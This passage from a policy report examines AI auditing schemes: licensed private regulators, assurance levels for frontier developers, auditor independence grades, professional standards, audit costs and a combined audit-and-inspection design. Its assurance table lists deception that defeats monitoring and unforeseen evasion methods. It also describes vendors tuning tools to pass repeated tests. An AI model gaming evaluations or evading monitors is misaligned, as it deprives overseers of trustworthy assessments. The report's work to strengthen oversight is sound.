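5. The government measures the results among each private regulator's clients. If they are poor, it can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Suppose the government requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at each employer's actual cut-off. One private regulator might run test CVs through every new version of a ranking tool. A competitor might connect to employers' systems and recalculate the ratio every month. Vendors would choose whichever was cheaper or less disruptive. Officials would then examine a random sample of employers that use each regulator's clients. If 2% of employers in one sample fell below 0.8 and 15% in the other did, officials would know where to look first, even if they understood neither company's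 software. (The difference might also reflect harder cases, so it would not settle the matter.)

The private regulators would compete on price and convenience, since all must achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that a compulsory market would attract investment in better testing tools. They doubt that governments could develop such tools even if they recruited top engineers.

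#### Objections and the replies to them

Private regulators could enter a race to leniency, winning clients by helping them evade the rules. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger but reply that the government would measure outcomes and could revoke licences, and that private regulators would have a reason to expose competitors who cheat. Officials would also have to watch perhaps five or ten firms instead of 1,000 companies. These are reasonable answers if the government is willing to revoke a licence. But with five private regulators and 1,000 companies, revoking one licence would leave about 200 companies looking for a replacement. Officials might hesitate to do that, as US prosecutors did with KPMG, so large fines would be a more credible threat.

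Hadfield and Clark point out that capture is already a risk with public regulators, because companies influence them through lobbying, shared professional networks and control of information. They also give two examples of intermediaries failing without proper supervision. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work and had too little money to oversee it before the two 737 MAX crashes. They conclude that the government would still need money and technical staff, though perhaps less of both than if it regulated every company itself. They add that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will.

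Some outcomes, unlike an impact ratio calculated from thousands of applications, are very hard to measure. Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is the risk that frontier models help someone make a biological weapon. They propose starting with a general principle, under which an expert group would license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable in this way. The group would develop more specific criteria as it learned. But it would learn almost nothing from a year without an attack about which testing company was good. It would have to judge methods instead of results, which the regulatory model was supposed to avoid.

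Another objection is that companies will want legal protection in return for accepting private regulation, as an early version of California's SB 813 would have given them. Hadfield and Clark leave this open, listing new approaches to legal liability among the issues private regulators and their clients would have to work out. Their account of the rating agencies is a good reason for caution. If legal protection doubled the amount at stake in a false pass to 100,000, the penalty would have to double too.

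Competition among private regulators also requires enough companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with only two or three companies could hardly support several regulators. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching regulators easier, but these measures cannot increase the number of frontier developers. Regulatory markets therefore look better suited to hiring or lending software, which has many vendors and countable outcomes, than to the frontier models in the paper's main example.

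The idea has had little testing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarises a 2024 workshop at the institute, a Toronto research centre that Hadfield once directed. The 33 experts who took part thought that governments still lacked clear goals and technical skill, that the market still needed licensing and insurance systems, and that pilot projects should come next.

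### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues focus on how much an audit of a frontier developer can establish. They define four AI Assurance Levels and give very uncertain cost estimates for each.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
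| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' internal workings, and any process or decision | Deception that also defeats the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites, at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

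The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Its assessment in January 2026 was that level 1 was achievable, level 2 should be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. The rules on independence become stricter at higher levels, and from level 3 someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from the proposal.

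A level 1 audit would cost a start-up with yearly sales of $2 million at least 15% of that revenue, so the scheme does not suit most vendors of high-risk applications. Stating a level on the audit report would still suit them. An employer reading about the CV tool would learn a lot from a note that the auditor had used only test CVs and had accepted the vendor's description of the system without checking it.

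Two other parts of the proposal would transfer well. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body, modelled on the US body that inspects company auditors, that could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They also want certificates to state the conditions they depend on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. A certificate for version 4.1 of the CV tool would stop applying when the vendor released a materially different version 4.2, and customers would know without having to ask.

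Random assignment of auditors works best in a market with hundreds of vendors and dozens of interchangeable auditors. Frontier developers are too few and too different for that. Many potential auditors also own shares in these companies or used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold such shares directly, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit that someone else leads. For audits of frontier developers, long engagements, deep access and payment by a third party are probably more realistic protections than random assignment.

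### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor with no financial ties to a client can still share the client's blind spots. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls and pays the auditor (the scale discussed earlier); how much technology the auditor shares with the system, such as the same family of AI model; and whether the client or its suppliers could have altered the evidence undetected. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an auditor who fails in one respect can give a worthless opinion however well it does in the others.

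Shared technology matters because many auditors now use AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. If either the auditor or the client will not disclose which model it uses, the scheme caps the technology grade at 1. METR's investigation at OpenAI, which relied on one of the models under investigation, would have scored poorly on technology.

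The paper's provisional minimum grade is 1 in every respect for low-risk systems and 2 for high-risk ones. For safety-critical systems, it is 3 for control and payment, 2 for technology and 3 for evidence. To see what the grades might mean in practice, Ghanem and Al-Bander built a mathematical model of four kinds of fault in an AI agent that checks invoices. The table shows how often an audit would find and report the kind of fault it handles worst.

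| Audit | Control and payment | Technology | Evidence | Faults reported, worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same AI model family, ordinary logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same AI model family, tamper-evident logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8.9% |
| High-risk minimum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Internal team, different technology, strongest evidence | 1 | 3 | 3 | 51.6% |

The internal team in the last row scores a higher percentage than the high-risk minimum, even though it would not meet that minimum's requirements. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore call their minimums placeholders. The percentages also depend on numbers they assumed rather than measured, such as that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and an outside firm paid by the client reports 90%. Gujarat's auditors, who were also outside firms paid by their clients, did far worse.

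The scheme is most useful for AI agents that act with little supervision, including those that frontier developers use inside their own companies. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a system which only scores applications for a human to decide on needs only a conventional audit. For the CV tool, the grade for evidence would still be worth reporting, because it would show whether the vendor could have changed the scores before the auditor saw them.

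### Standards for auditors and their firms

ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, can already be used to raise standards among certifiers. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it covers the auditor's impartiality but not shared technology or the integrity of evidence. Under the incentive condition, its rules against selling advice reduce the gain from a false pass, and the threat of losing accreditation adds to the penalty, though the client still pays the certifier. The standard does little for the CV tool directly because it does not cover product audits.

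The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with individual auditors. The government judged the market too immature to certify audit methods or accredit audit firms, since technical standards are still emerging and a certificate could imply a consensus that does not exist. It is bringing together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and list the information they should get from clients. Certification or registration of professionals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. An £11 million fund is meant to pay for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

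The UK government is right that the quality of AI assurance sold in the country is unclear. It counted 524 companies selling assurance and about 12,500 people working in the field, but no accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates of competence. The government also wants the industry to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than £18 billion by 2035, so it has a reason to avoid rules that would close many firms.

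Licensing individual auditors could affect incentives more than licensing audit firms, because the owners of a disgraced firm can start another one under a new name. An auditor who earns 60,000 a year could lose up to 300,000 if barred from practising for five years. A voluntary code of ethics carries no such penalty. The UK plan will improve auditors' skills more than their honesty until the law requires them to register and someone has the power to strike them off.

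Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?*, a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify auditors. Some thought that standards restrict audits too much in practice. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since an auditor of lending software needs different knowledge from an auditor of social media.

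They also define third-party audits more strictly than most laws do, counting an auditor as a third party only if it has no contract with the client, and as a second party otherwise. By that definition, nearly all the "third-party" audits that governments have required, including those in New York and those of online platforms, are second-party audits. Lawmakers who want the stricter kind need to specify who appoints and pays the auditor, because an audit can be called "third-party" even when the client does both.

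Skilled and honest auditors can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Any proposal can usefully be judged by whether it avoids these failures.

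### What audits cost and who can afford them

Official estimates of audit fees are scarce. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected verification to cost the supplier of a high-risk system between €3,000 and €7,500. At the daily rate in the earlier staffing example (30 days' work for 40,000), the higher figure would buy less than six days. That may be enough to review documents and repeat a few tests, but it is not enough for an independent examination of a complicated system. A government that expects one at that price may get the same result as Gujarat, where the usual audit fee was lower than the cost of the tests.

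The audit fee may also be a smaller expense than the quality management system a company needs. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up such a system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. A subsidy that covered only the audit fee would do little for a start-up that had to build the system first.

The delay from an audit can be as damaging as the fee. The UK government cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure technology products, in which certification took six months to a year on average. Many companies opted out because of the cost. A large vendor can sell its other products while it waits, but a start-up with one product has to pay salaries with nothing to sell. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that requiring even the lowest of their audit levels might stop some start-ups from launching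 a product.

#### Spreading the fee

A levy proportional to turnover would protect small vendors, and auditors would no longer be paid directly by the companies they audit. If the 1,000 vendors in the earlier example had a combined turnover of 20 billion, a levy of 0.2% would raise the 40 million needed to audit every system. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million would pay 4,000 instead of 40,000. A company with a turnover of 1 billion would pay 2 million, fifty times the price of its own audit, and would object. Auditing fewer systems would reduce the levy for both companies.

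Customers can also share an audit. If 200 employers use the same CV tool and split the cost of one 40,000 audit, each pays 200, whereas 200 separate audits would cost 8 million in total. However, New York's experience shows that a pooled result can hide discrimination at a particular employer. A compromise would be one full audit of the tool plus a short calculation from each employer's own records, using the same script. If the calculation cost 500, each employer would pay 700 in total.

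Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, make a similar argument about general-purpose models that other companies build on. A small European company cannot force a large American supplier to explain its model, so Soder and Oueslati want the supplier to pay for one outside assessment that all its customers can rely on. They would exempt a supplier only if it could not find a qualified assessor after searching for four weeks. The EU's voluntary code of practice now has a similar rule, which requires signatories to get an independent evaluation if they can find a qualified evaluator. An upstream assessment would save the CV vendor the cost of testing the underlying model, but the vendor would still have to pay to test its own additions.

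#### Doing less work, or doing it once

Tiering audits by risk saves money if systems are placed in the right tiers. But vendors know more about their own systems than the regulator does and will prefer the cheapest tier. If vendors may classify their own systems, as the EU often allows, the regulator needs to inspect some of those in the low tier to check whether they belong there.

Mutual recognition saves a vendor from repeating an audit in every country. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represent the population, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one asks panels of ordinary people to judge individual cases. Each country sets its own targets and licenses the regulators it trusts. A company then chooses a private regulator licensed in every country where it wants to sell. Governments do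 not have to agree on common rules, which can be difficult. An effort to harmonise medical device rules that began in 1992 had failed after twenty years.

Smaller countries could rely partly on supervision that larger ones pay for. But if every country assumed that another was checking, none would check, so a country that recognises foreign audits should recheck some of them itself, using local data.

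Automated testing reduces the cost of repeating an audit more than the cost of the first one. Once an auditor has built a good set of test CVs, it can run them on every new version for very little money. Goyal and colleagues found that the number of queries matters most for measuring a fairness gap, and automation makes queries cheap. However, a vendor that sees the same test repeatedly can adjust its tool to pass. Brundage and colleagues would therefore prohibit developers from keeping or training on the test questions, and would hide marked items among them to detect any developer that did. They also think auditors might spend some of the savings on more extensive tests, so fees may fall less than computing costs.

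### Audits that feed an inspectorate

A government could combine these proposals, using private auditors where they add the most and public inspectors to keep both auditors and vendors honest. The earlier cost example ended with a plan to audit the 200 riskiest of 1,000 systems and inspect 40 of the others at random. Under that plan, the regulator could also assign the auditors, back-check 20% of their audits by repeating half the work, and pay for everything from the levy.

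| Task | Number a year | Cost | Full-time specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the riskiest systems | 200 | 8 million | 30 private auditors |
| Back-checks | 40 | 0.8 million | 3 public inspectors |
| Random inspections | 40 | 1.6 million | 6 public inspectors |
| Total | 280 | 10.4 million | 39 |

This costs about a quarter as much as auditing every system. The start-up with a turnover of 2 million would pay a levy of about 1,040 a year. Nine inspectors is a small team, but the regulator would also need lawyers and complaint handlers.

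Each part makes the others more useful. Auditors would file their test data and a copy of the system with the regulator, so an inspector could repeat the test later. Random inspections would show whether systems in the low-risk tier were in fact low-risk. If 5% of those systems are in breach and inspectors catch 60% of breaches, they should find about one breach in 40 inspections. If they found six, the regulator would know that it had set the boundary of the tier in the wrong place.

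The regulator could use complaints to decide which audits to repeat first. Suppose the auditor of the CV tool reports an impact ratio of 0.85, and three women then complain about three different employers. Each complaint looks weak on its own, but if employers have to register the tools they use, the regulator can see that all three used version 4.1. It can then obtain the employers' records, calculate a ratio of 0.58, and investigate why it differs from the audited figure. The auditor may have lied or used unsuitable test CVs, or the employers may have used a stricter cut-off than the vendor described. Only lying deserves the large penalty, but the regulator can have the tool corrected in all three cases.

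The regulator would need three rules to protect this arrangement from its own staff shortages. It should not be able to close a complaint merely because the system has passed an audit. It should reserve the nine inspectors for inspections and back-checks, since the Dutch authority's experience suggests that complaints would otherwise take up their time. It should also publish how often back-checks contradict each auditor, so that outsiders can see whether it acts on the results.

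No government has tried this whole combination on AI, but a pilot in one field, such as hiring, could test its most important part. The regulator could assign auditors to half of the 200 systems at random, let vendors choose the auditors for the other half, and back-check 40 audits in each group. If false passes were as common as in Gujarat, the regulator could expect to find about 12 where vendors chose the auditor and about two where the full set of reforms applied, a difference large enough to see after one year.
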